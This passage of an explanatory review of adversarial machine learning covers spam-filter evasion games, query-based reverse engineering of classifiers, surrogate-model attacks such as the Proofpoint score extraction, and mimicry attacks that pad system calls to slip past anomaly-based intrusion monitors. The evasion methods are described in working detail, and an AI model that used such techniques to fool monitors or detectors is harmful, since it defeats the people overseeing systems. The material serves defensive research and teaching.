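*F*(*i*, *w*) = min { *F*(*i* − 1, *w*), *c<sub>i</sub>* + *F*(*i* − 1, *w* − *g<sub>i</sub>*) },

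where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of word *i* and *g<sub>i</sub>* its worth in steps. The first option skips the word and the second buys it. *F* is zero when no steps remain, and infinite when steps remain but words do not. For *F*(3, 30), skipping the third word leaves 30 steps for two words worth 25, which is impossible. Buying it leaves 21 steps; buying the second leaves 10, which the first can cover. The total is 3.

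If the spammer stores each value of *F*, he only has to work it out once. With 1,000 words and 30 steps, he has to find 30,000 values instead of checking 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations of words. Finer steps bring the answer as close to exact as he likes but take longer.

### Working back from the message

Now it is the owner's turn. The spammer has changed only one of the quantities that naive Bayes uses, the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. Dalvi and colleagues replace it with

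*P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*′|+) = Σ *P*(*x*|+), over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′.

The sum includes *x*′ itself if he would have left it alone, either because it already passes or because disguising it costs too much.

The spammer would have produced the disguised message in the example from the original pitch, or from any version that already contained one or two of the three words, since he would have needed to add all the missing ones. A version with all three would have passed unchanged. Eight possible originals therefore lead to the same message, and every spam of this type now contains all three words. If each word occurs independently in a fifth of legitimate mail, only 1 legitimate message in 125 contains all three, so the words the spammer added to look legitimate are now strong evidence of spam. Adding up the probabilities of the eight originals moves the message from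 0.4 below the threshold to about 7.4 above it.

A long message has far too many possible originals to check one by one, but most are easy to rule out. A word can belong to the disguise only if removing it alone would push the message back over the threshold, because otherwise the spammer would have left it out. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if *x*′ is the cheapest disguise for some message, it is also the cheapest disguise for every partly disguised version of that message. The filter can therefore begin with originals that are one change away. In the experiments, considering only those originals worked well, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

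The new filter lets the undisguised pitch through. A spammer who can disguise it for 3 and gain 20 would never send it as it is, so no original leads to that message and the sum gives it a probability of zero as spam. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this helps legitimate messages that the plain filter had wrongly blocked, which now pass because a spammer would have disguised them.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

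Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words at a penalty to him of 1 per word, add words totalling up to 200 characters at a penalty of 0.1 per character, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The table gives the results with the false-positive penalty at 10.

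| Spammer's changes | Spam that the plain filter missed | Spam that the adversary-aware filter missed | Legitimate messages blocked (plain / aware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested | 2 / not tested |
| Added words, equal cost | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

When the spammer added words, every spam message got past the plain filter. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, while the plain filter had missed 94 without an attack. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters less likely to flag a message as spam. The plain filter then missed 165 unaltered spam messages, and the adversary-aware filter missed 164 after the spammer added words.

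Swapping words for synonyms helped the spammer less than adding words did against the plain filter, since most words have few synonyms. It helped more against the aware filter, which missed about a third of the spam. This is probably because a spammer who adds words picks the same few very effective ones for almost every message, so the filter can recognise spam by them, while the synonyms he can use depend on what each message already says.

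The spammer in this experiment had exactly the costs the filter's designers assumed and chose his changes by the method they expected. The results therefore show that the filter can undo a disguise it has correctly predicted, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle spammers who do something else.

### Why repeated play did not settle

Dalvi and colleagues then repeated the contest over successive rounds. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and used it to plan how to disguise his next messages. The filter's owner used the same model to predict what the spammer would do. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values.

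This happens because good words stop working after the spammer uses them and work again after he stops. In one round, he adds the words most strongly associated with legitimate email, which makes them common in spam. The next model, trained on that spam, no longer counts them as signs of legitimate email, so he switches to others. The first words then become rare in spam again, the following model counts them as signs of legitimate email, and he goes back to them.

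The game could still have an equilibrium, because each player was responding only to the other's last move. A spammer who remembered two rounds could have predicted the third. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people with longer memories, who respond to the classifiers they remember but give older ones less weight, at a rate the modeller can vary.

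### If the assumptions fail

Suppose the filter's owner assumes that each word costs the spammer 1 when it really costs 8. The spammer sends his pitch undisguised because disguising it would cost too much. The filter lets through a message that the plain filter would have caught, because its owner expected a spammer to disguise it.

The assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly is just as doubtful. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic and had their attacker learn about the filter by sending it test messages instead. Naveiro and colleagues kept the structure of the game but dropped the assumption of shared knowledge. In their version, the filter's owner specifies a range of plausible values for the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs about the filter. A computer draws 1,000 imaginary spammers from that range and counts how many would have turned each possible original message into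 the one that arrived. The counts go into Dalvi's sum in place of certainties about what the spammer would do.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam against a spammer who could add two words. It missed 5.7 per cent of the spam, while plain naive Bayes missed all of it. The method did worse on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, where it missed 30.5 per cent of the spam and blocked 13.2 per cent of legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes missed all the spam there too, and blocked 28.3 per cent of legitimate mail. The researchers also varied the spammer's estimate of his chances of getting caught. When it was close to what the filter's owner expected, a filter built on a single fixed estimate did about as well as one that allowed for a little uncertainty, and allowing for too much reduced accuracy. When it was further from what the owner expected, the filter that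 allowed for uncertainty was more accurate.

Dalvi's other weak assumption is that the spammer thinks he faces a plain filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that the game stops after two replies, so the spammer never responds to the improved filter. A spammer who understood that filter could beat it by spending a little more than he needs to. Suppose he can also add a fourth word, worth 1.5, for 1. With all four words the message is 1.9 below the threshold, and it stays below if any one of them is removed, so it is not the cheapest disguise for the pitch or for any version with some of the four words missing. The filter therefore gives it the ordinary score and lets it pass, with the spammer paying 4 instead of 3.

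### Committing to a filter first

The filter's owner can avoid this trap by choosing a filter on the assumption that the spammer will study it and adapt. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the filter's owner the leader.

They rejected two obvious alternatives. The first is to assume that the spammer wants to hurt the filter's owner as much as possible. Spammers want profit, so a filter built on that assumption can be needlessly pessimistic. The second is to assume that both sides move at once and to play a Nash equilibrium, as *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) does. That is safe only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the spammer plays his part in it, and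 he knows nothing about the filter beforehand. A spammer who can send himself test messages violates the last condition, because he can learn how the filter behaves. The Stackelberg assumption, however, gives the spammer too much knowledge, since email providers do not publish their filters in full.

The owner must now judge each candidate filter by how the spammer would respond to it, so the owner's optimisation problem contains the spammer's. Such two-level problems are NP-hard even in their simplest form. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by letting the spammer move a message anywhere, with a penalty based on the squared distance he moves it. His best response is then to shift each feature in proportion to its weight in the filter, and the owner can put this response directly into the calculation. In one version, every message shifts by the same amount, and the solution is a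 known type of classifier that leaves a wider margin on the spam side of the boundary.

They trained filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later email, in date order. The best Stackelberg filter significantly beat a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. It beat the filter based on a Nash equilibrium in only 16 comparisons and lost in 14. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that filters should take the spammer into account, but hardly any that one order of moves is better than the other. The game-theoretic filters had little advantage on the collection that spanned only a few months, and their advantage on the main collection shrank with more training data. The changes in this email were real, unlike the attacks in Dalvi's test, although some of them may have had nothing to do with evasion.

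Li and Vorobeychik object that spammers cannot change a message's features freely, because a word is either in the message or not. They solve the Stackelberg game for such yes-or-no features, and also offer a simpler method that works with almost any classifier. The filter's owner computes the spammer's best disguises against the current filter, adds them to the training data as spam, retrains, and repeats. If the process converges, the final filter minimises an upper bound on the owner's loss. They argue that retraining once gives little protection, because the spammer then adapts to the new filter.

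### When the other player is not an enemy

People who mean no harm also adapt to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by how many books their parents own, parents would buy books that nobody reads.

In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which answers 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The other player, Contestant, knows *f* and changes each item *x* into Δ(*x*) at a cost *c*. Jury wants *f*(Δ(*x*)) to match the right label for the original *x* as often as possible. Contestant wants to maximise the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Getting a rejected item accepted raises *f* by 2, so he will change the item if he can do so at a cost of less than 2.

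Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and 50 more books cost exactly 2. It should demand 150. Families that start with more than 100 will buy the rest and the others will not, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. A family with 110 books has to buy 40 useless ones, but Jury's payoff does not count this as a loss. An email provider that raised its threshold in this way would require honest senders to rewrite their messages.

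Raising the bar works when costs are "separable", which means that

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max {0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)}

for some functions *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>. Jury can then rank everything by *c*<sub>2</sub> and only has to choose a threshold, which an algorithm can do quickly from examples. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

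*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because they imply that, for any two items, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. The school example meets this condition because having fewer books is free. The condition fails for Dalvi's spammer, who can add words but not remove them. If two messages each contain a word that the other lacks, he cannot turn either into the other.

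Hardt and colleagues also tested their classifier when Jury is wrong about the costs. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and simulated spammers whose true costs were not separable and differed from those the algorithm assumed. The classifier still beat a standard support vector machine, even when the spammers made only small changes. This is encouraging for a filter owner who can only guess at costs, though the errors in the assumed costs were random noise and an added distance term, which are milder than being wrong about what the spammer wants.

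### How hard it is to find a stable filter

The alternating scores in Dalvi's repeated game leave open whether a better procedure would have found a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the filter. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) answer a general version of this question in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*.

Whether plain retraining finds a stable point depends on a number *ρ*, which grows with how strongly the data change in response to the model. Suppose a filter has a single setting whose stable value is 10, and each retraining overshoots to the other side. If *ρ* is 0.5, each overshoot is half the previous error, so a setting that starts at 12 moves to 9, 10.5, 9.75 and so on towards 10. If *ρ* is 1, it alternates between 12 and 8 forever, as Dalvi's filter did between its two scores. The owner could find the stable value here by averaging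 12 and 8, and Anagnostides and colleagues confirm that efficient methods for finding a stable point exist even when *ρ* is very slightly above 1.

Just beyond that, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody has an efficient method, even if the data change linearly with the model. If the owner can learn only by retraining the model and looking at the result, the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the number of settings. These are worst cases, and a particular spam filter may be much easier to stabilise.

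Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in Hardt's game, it is hard to find even a classifier that Jury cannot improve by changing the label of a single item. They do not determine how hard it is to find a stable point in this game, but suspect that it may be easier.

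## A spammer who learns the filter by testing it

A spammer who cannot see a filter's weights can still open an account with the email provider, send himself test messages and note which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek analysed how well this would work. Their spammer knows which features the filter uses, or can guess some of them, and he knows how much less useful each change would make his message to him. He begins with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He has to learn everything else from test messages, each of which shows him only whether the filter blocks it.

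### The cheapest message that passes

Let *a*(*x*) be the cost to the spammer of sending message *x* instead of the pitch he would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost of a filter *c* is

MAC(*c*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*), over all *x* that *c* labels harmless.

In adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), a task defined by Lowd and Meek, the spammer queries the filter to find a message that gets past it at the minimum cost, the same cost he could achieve if he knew the filter perfectly. A type of filter is ACRE learnable if he can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and with the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. Polynomial growth means that the number of queries grows with, for example, the square or cube of the number of features, instead of doubling with every extra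 feature. A type of filter is ACRE *k*-learnable if, within the same limit on queries, he can only be sure of finding a message with at most *k* times the minimum cost.

The spammer needs to find only one message that passes the filter and is close to the one he wants to send. He can do this without copying the whole filter or learning the weights of words he would never use.

How many queries the spammer needs depends on the filter and on how much more useful some messages are to him than others. If every message were equally useful, he could send the harmless one he already has and would need no queries. At the other extreme, suppose the filter blocks everything except two messages, the one he has and the one he wants. He can find the second only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search, and 100 yes-or-no features allow 2<sup>100</sup> messages.

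Lowd and Meek mostly assume a linear cost,

*a*(*x*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>a</sup>|,

where *x*<sup>a</sup> is the ideal pitch and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high price, and removing most other words a low one.

### Features that change by degrees

Suppose the filter is linear, meaning it scores a message by adding up weighted features, as naive Bayes does. Suppose also that the features are continuous, like the share of a message in capital letters.

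The spammer changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the harmless message until the label flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ in a single feature, so that feature must have a nonzero weight. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness, because it shows whether raising the feature raises or lowers the score. Finding the pair takes at most one query per feature.

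He then repeatedly halves the distance between the two messages until he has one that only just passes, and moves the feature one more unit in the safe direction. The message's score is now below the threshold by almost exactly the weight of that feature. From there he changes each of the other features in turn, doubling the change until the filter blocks the message and then halving the interval to find the exact point where blocking starts. A feature that gets the message blocked after a change of half a unit has twice the weight of the first.

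For example, suppose a filter has two features, with weights of 2 and 3. Changing the first costs the spammer 1 per unit, changing the second costs 2, and his ideal pitch scores 4 above the threshold. He knows only the costs. If his sign witness concerns the first feature, he builds a message that is one unit of that feature, or 2 points, below the threshold. Raising the second feature by two-thirds of a unit brings the message to the threshold, so he concludes that the second weight is 1.5 times the first. He never learns the true weights, but he can use the ratio to work out which feature is better to change. If the first weight is taken as 1, the first feature gives him 1 unit of weight per unit of cost, and the second gives him only 0.75.

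He therefore returns to his ideal pitch and changes only the first feature until the message passes. That takes 2 units and costs 2. Changing only the second feature would take 4/3 of a unit and cost about 2.67. A mixture would cost something in between, because each point he took off with the second feature would cost more than with the first.

These measurements are approximate, so the spammer may change his message slightly more than he needs to. He can make the excess as small as he likes, and halving it takes only about one more query per search. Many features also have a limited range, which is a harder constraint in practice. If the share of capital letters is already zero, he cannot lower it further and has to change the next best feature as well.

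### Words that are either present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word occurs, so the spammer cannot approach the filter's threshold in small steps. Lowd and Meek prove that for such filters, even finding out whether each word makes a message more or less likely to be classified as spam is NP-hard.

Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 10 and 14, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any message that scores more than 17. The fifth word changes the label only if the others add up to exactly 17. At 16 or less the message passes with or without it, and at 18 or more the filter blocks it either way. To see the fifth word's effect, the spammer has to find the combination of 3 and 14. He can try all 16 combinations of four words, but several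 hundred words have far too many combinations to try.

The spammer can do without this information. If all changes are equally undesirable to him, he can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts with a message that passes and lists how it differs from the one he wants to send. He then tries undoing each change, or replacing two changes with one new one, and keeps the result if the message still passes. Each success reduces the number of changes by one. He stops when neither step works any more.

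Suppose the spammer's pitch scores 6 points above the filter's threshold. Two words that each lower the score by 3 points would be enough to get it through, but he starts with five words that each lower it by 1.4, for a total of 7. If he removes any one of them, the other four lower the score by only 5.6 and the filter blocks the message. But he can replace two of them with one 3-point word, which raises the total reduction to 7.2. Doing this again raises it to 7.4, and he can then drop the last of the original words, leaving only the two 3-point words.

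The general proof works by contradiction. Let *G* be the number of points the disguise has to remove. Suppose the smallest possible disguise has *m* changes and the spammer is stuck with one that has more than 2*m*, not counting changes the two share.

- The cheapest disguise removes at least *G* points with *m* changes, so its best change removes at least *G*/*m*.
- The spammer can arrange 2*m* of his own changes into *m* pairs, with at least one change left over. The pairs together must remove less than *G*, since otherwise he could have undone the leftover change.
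- At least one pair therefore removes less than *G*/*m*. Replacing it with the best change from the cheapest disguise would give him a shorter message that still passes, so he was not stuck.

The argument fails if words have different prices, because replacing two cheap changes with one expensive change may raise the cost.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters that they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another linear method common in text classification. The messages had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, far more than a spammer could guess or control, so the simulated spammer worked from one of three lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words.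 Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
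| Maximum entropy | Common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

None of the disguises changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, and the proven limit was twice the minimum. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it gave large weights to more words, so the spammer had to change fewer words.

These figures exclude runs in which the spammer found no sign witness and so could not start the attack. This happened in 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent of those against maximum entropy. The spammer could change only words in the body of the email, and sometimes other features, such as those of the subject line, determined the label regardless of the body. Lowd and Meek point out that a real spammer could start again with another pair of messages or edit the subject line too.

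The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. At one message per second, 261,000 queries take three days and 10,000 take less than three hours. A spammer attacking naive Bayes can cut the queries by nine-tenths if he uses the common words instead of the whole dictionary, though he then has to add 11 more words to the final message. With the whole dictionary, the worst run took almost 6.5 million queries. The simulated filter also never changed, whereas a provider might retrain a real one before the spammer finished. Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work against a filter that changes.

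### Detectors with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results beyond linear filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex-inducing classifier has a convex set on at least one side of its boundary. These classifiers include linear filters and detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it.

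The attacker's task is easiest when the set of items the detector flags is convex, meaning that anything between two flagged items is also flagged. He sets a limit on the total change he will make to his item, then tests every version that puts all of that change into a single feature, either raising or lowering it. With *D* features this takes at most 2*D* queries. If the detector flags all of these versions, it must also flag every other version within the limit, so he tries a larger limit. If one of them passes, he tries a smaller limit.

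In the earlier example with weights of 2 and 3, a budget of 1 fails, and budgets of 4 and 2 succeed. Every budget between 1 and 2 fails, so the attacker narrows the search to 2, the smallest budget that works, without measuring the weight of the second feature. Even on linear filters, a refined version of this search needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method. Nelson and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features.

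If the harmless side is convex, as with the sphere, the harmless item that needs the least change from the original spam may differ from it in several features, so an attacker who tests changes to one feature at a time can miss it. Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method for this case, but the number of queries it needs grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies the queries by about 32.

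The way the attacker counts his costs matters even more. So far the total has been the sum of the costs of the individual changes. If it is the straight-line distance from the original item instead, small changes to many features at once become cheap, and testing one feature at a time no longer rules them out. When the malicious side is convex, guaranteeing an item within 1 + *ε* times the minimum can then take at least

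[(1 + *ε*)<sup>2</sup> / ((1 + *ε*)<sup>2</sup> − 1)]<sup>(*D* − 2)/2</sup>

queries. To get within twice the minimum with 100 features, that is about 1.3 million queries. With 1,000 features, it is more than 10<sup>62</sup>. This is a bound for the worst detector in the family, and many real ones, including all linear filters, are much easier.

Nelson and colleagues assume the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, but a spammer can only submit emails and may not know how to write one with exactly the values he wants. They also note that queries that start from the attacker's ideal item make his intentions easier to infer.

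### What a flagged query costs

A count of queries treats a test message that reaches the inbox and one that the filter blocks as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security systems, where a flagged query can get the attacker's account suspended or his internet address blocked. They write his cost as

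cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> · *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> · *c*<sub>flagged</sub>.

Every query costs *c*<sub>0</sub>, which covers things like bandwidth and rate limits. A flagged query costs *c*<sub>flagged</sub> on top, which is usually far more.

Lowd and Meek did not report how many of their queries the filter blocked, but it must have blocked a large share. In their basic algorithm for yes-or-no features, every query that passes makes the disguise one change shorter, so the number that pass cannot exceed the number of changes in the first disguise. If the faster version in the experiment behaved similarly, the filter blocked nearly all of the 261,000 messages in a typical dictionary attack on naive Bayes.

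Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often queries get flagged in attacks on image classifiers where the attacker sees only labels. In existing attacks, between 50 and 84 per cent of queries were flagged, largely because the attacks keep testing points close to the classifier's boundary, where about half of all guesses land on the flagged side.

Suppose the attacker knows that the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 100 steps. He can find it in about seven queries by repeatedly halving the interval, but about half of those queries are flagged. Starting at the safe end and moving one step at a time may take 100 queries, with only the last one flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With a single egg, the only sure method is to try every floor from the bottom. An attacker who can risk two flagged queries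 can move in steps of ten until a query is flagged, then return to the last safe point and continue in single steps, which takes about 20 queries at most.

They tested this idea on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The cautious version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. Facebook's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the cautious one about 12. The detector did not penalize anyone, so these estimates depend on their reading of Facebook's rules. At seven violations per account, a spammer with 261,000 blocked messages would need more than 37,000 accounts, although an email provider would be more likely to act against the sending addresses.

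*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) makes the opposite complaint, that cautious attacks ignore the burden of making harmless queries. Some of these attacks make about a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. On the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, the attacker might lose ten accounts because of the flagged queries. He would need about 400 more for the harmless ones if he opened a new account whenever he reached the daily limit.

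One remedy is for the attacker to choose each test point according to how much worse a flagged query is for him than an unflagged one. If it is nine times as bad, he tests a point one-tenth of the way from the safe end of the range to the flagged end. If both are equally bad, he tests the midpoint, as in an ordinary binary search, and if a flagged query is infinitely worse, he moves from the safe end one step at a time. Combined with a similar change to how the attack picks its direction, this method improved on existing attacks by up to 40 per cent in some settings.

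A defender can also look for the probing itself, since an attacker's queries tend to resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes two such defences. One compares queries from the same account, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. The other, Blacklight, compares every query with earlier queries from all users, but the researchers evaded it with a modified version of an existing attack. They also warn that both defences may flag a run of similar but innocent images, such as stills from a security camera.

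### Practising on a copy

When the spammer can't easily test many messages on the real filter, a copy is useful because he can test as many as he likes on it without the provider seeing them. He can train this surrogate himself, as Biggio and Roli's gray-box attacker does. The *Create Proxy AI Model* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of security techniques, also lists the option of using a model that someone else has trained. Either way, he relies on transfer, meaning that messages that evade the surrogate also evade the real filter.

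Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a spammer who develops his attack entirely on a surrogate model triggers no flags while preparing it, but the attack succeeds less often because he has not fitted it to the actual filter. If he builds the surrogate from the filter's answers, he has to send queries that get flagged, because he needs examples of what the filter flags as well as what it allows.

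Proofpoint, an email security company, made its filter much easier to learn by writing the filter's scores into the headers of emails. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for collecting these scores and training a copy of the filter on them. According to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, they sent many emails through the filter and trained a neural network to predict one of its scores from the words in each email. The score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They then searched the copy for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that raised the score, and "software", "99" and "unsub" were among those that lowered it. They used this knowledge to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

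A spammer can learn much more from a filter's scores than from its labels. Lowd and Meek's spammer learns about a word only when it tips a message over the threshold, so he has to test messages close to that threshold. Someone who sees scores can learn from any email, including ordinary ones that nobody would block.

Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It said that the filter did not use the copied score directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers' emails went undetected. MITRE ATLAS gives much the same account, but neither source gives a success rate. The case is therefore good evidence that an outsider can copy part of a commercial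 filter, but weaker evidence of how much spam they could have delivered.

Proofpoint's advice to its customers shows how an outsider might have obtained the scores. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server could return the message with the score still in its header. Proofpoint recommended rejecting such messages before they reached that server, and said customers could also turn the header off.

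Recent attacks on malware detectors combine a surrogate model with a few queries to the real detector. *DroidBreaker* (2026) disguises Android programs. It first works out which components matter most and roughly where the detector's boundary lies. It then evaded one detector 70 per cent of the time within 10 queries, but did far worse when it skipped this preparation.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that practises on a surrogate to learn a general policy for which change to make next and when to risk a query. The program then applies that policy to the real target, which returns only labels. Across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, carrying over the policy succeeded 82 per cent more often than carrying over disguises finished on the surrogate. Against seven Android malware detectors, the program evaded detection in 78.8 per cent of attempts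 on average, even though its surrogates were trained on different data from the targets.

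## An intruder who imitates normal activity

Unlike a spam filter, which examines a finished message, an intrusion monitor checks a user's activity while it is still under way. It may record which files the user opens, which programs they start and how much data they send, and it can raise an alarm before an intruder has finished. To stay hidden, the intruder therefore has to make every step look ordinary.

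### Learning what is normal

Some monitors search for signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered such monitors trivial to bypass, because an intruder only has to vary the attack slightly. They were more interested in anomaly detection, in which a monitor learns from a record of normal activity and flags anything different. This kind of monitor needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. However, it may also flag an employee who works through the night for the first time, and it will miss a thief who does nothing unusual.

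One long-standing kind of anomaly detection uses system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built monitors that learned which short sequences of calls a program normally makes. They took the idea from the immune system, which attacks what it does not recognise as part of the body.

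Wagner and Soto tested pH, a descendant of these monitors. During training, pH learns the runs of six consecutive calls that a program makes. Afterwards it counts the unfamiliar runs among the latest 128 calls, raises alarms and slows the program down. The delay doubles with each unfamiliar run, so ten of them make it 1,024 times as long.

This works well against a careless intruder. Someone who takes over a mail program might write to a file, start listening for network connections and launch a new process in immediate succession. A mail program rarely does that, so several of the runs would be unfamiliar.

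### Padding an attack with harmless calls

Wagner and Soto's intruder knows how pH works and can predict most of what it has learned. He does this by examining several other machines with the same software and keeping only the runs of system calls that are normal on all of them. This list may leave out some permitted runs, but he needs only one way to attack undetected. Wagner and Soto also assume that he can take over a program without making any system calls, which many, but not all, common security flaws allow.

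Suppose, for example, that the monitor checks runs of three calls instead of six. In training, the program sometimes made the calls *open, read, time, write* and at other times *time, write, close*. The intruder wants to open the password file, write a new account into it and close it. The run *open, write, close* is unfamiliar, so the monitor would flag it. He therefore makes the calls *open, read, time, write, close*, reading nothing from the file and ignoring the time. All three runs in this sequence appeared in training, so the monitor does not flag it, although the program never made all five calls in a row.

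The trick works because the monitor records the names of the system calls but ignores their arguments. Opening the password file looks the same as opening any other file. The intruder can also make a call with an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. The call fails and changes nothing, but the monitor still counts it as an ordinary *open*. Wagner and Soto found that they could neutralise nearly every system call this way. One of the few exceptions is *exit*, which ends the program whatever its argument.

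They turned the search for a disguise into a calculation. Let *A* be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and let *M* be the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's purpose. He can evade the monitor if and only if the two sets overlap:

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅.

If his attack consists of the calls *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>, …, *M<sub>n</sub>*, then *M* contains every sequence of the form

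*N*\* *M*<sub>1</sub> *N*\* *M*<sub>2</sub> *N*\* … *N*\* *M<sub>n</sub>* *N*\*,

where *N*\* stands for any number of harmless calls, including none. Whether pH accepts the next call depends only on the previous five. Wagner and Soto could therefore draw *A* as a map in which each place is a set of five recent calls and each road is a permitted next call. A program then searched the map for a route that includes the intruder's calls in the right order. It took less than a second.

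### The test, and what the disguise cost

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of activity from wuftpd, a file server program, as it handled hundreds of large downloads. They then tested pH against a ready-made attack script that exploits a flaw in wuftpd. The script makes 15 system calls, which give the intruder full privileges, free him from the part of the disk to which the server confines him, and open a shell where he can type any command. pH detected the script in its original form.

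Nine of the 15 calls moved up one directory at a time, so Wagner and Soto replaced them with a single call. The search still found no safe route, because three of the remaining calls never appeared in the server's normal activity. One created a directory, and the intruder could use an existing directory instead. The other two were necessary for opening a shell, so the intruder had to give up the shell. Wagner and Soto had him add an account with full privileges to the password file instead, which took eight calls in all. This time the search found a route of 135 calls, of which 127 were padding.

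The intruder gave up much of his flexibility to imitate normal activity. He had no shell in which to look around and decide what to do next, so he had to choose his action in advance and write it into the attack, which ended by shutting down the program he had taken over. He also needed a flaw that let him insert enough code for all 135 calls. But the new account would let him log in later with full privileges, so he lost less flexibility than it first seems.

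Wagner and Soto never ran the disguised attack on a live machine. They checked the sequence of calls with a program stricter than pH, and that program found no unfamiliar runs. This is good evidence that pH would not have noticed the calls, but it does not show that the whole break-in would have worked. They also tested only one script, one server program and one monitor, and did not measure how well an intruder could predict what a monitor on someone else's machine had learned.

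The work also requires skill, though perhaps only from one person. The original script already included code to escape from confinement, and Wagner and Soto found the same code in many other scripts. They suggested that people who write such scripts might one day add ways to evade popular monitors. To make this harder, they advised designers to check the arguments of calls and whether each call succeeds, and to keep the record of normal activity as small and precise as possible.

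### Changing what counts as normal

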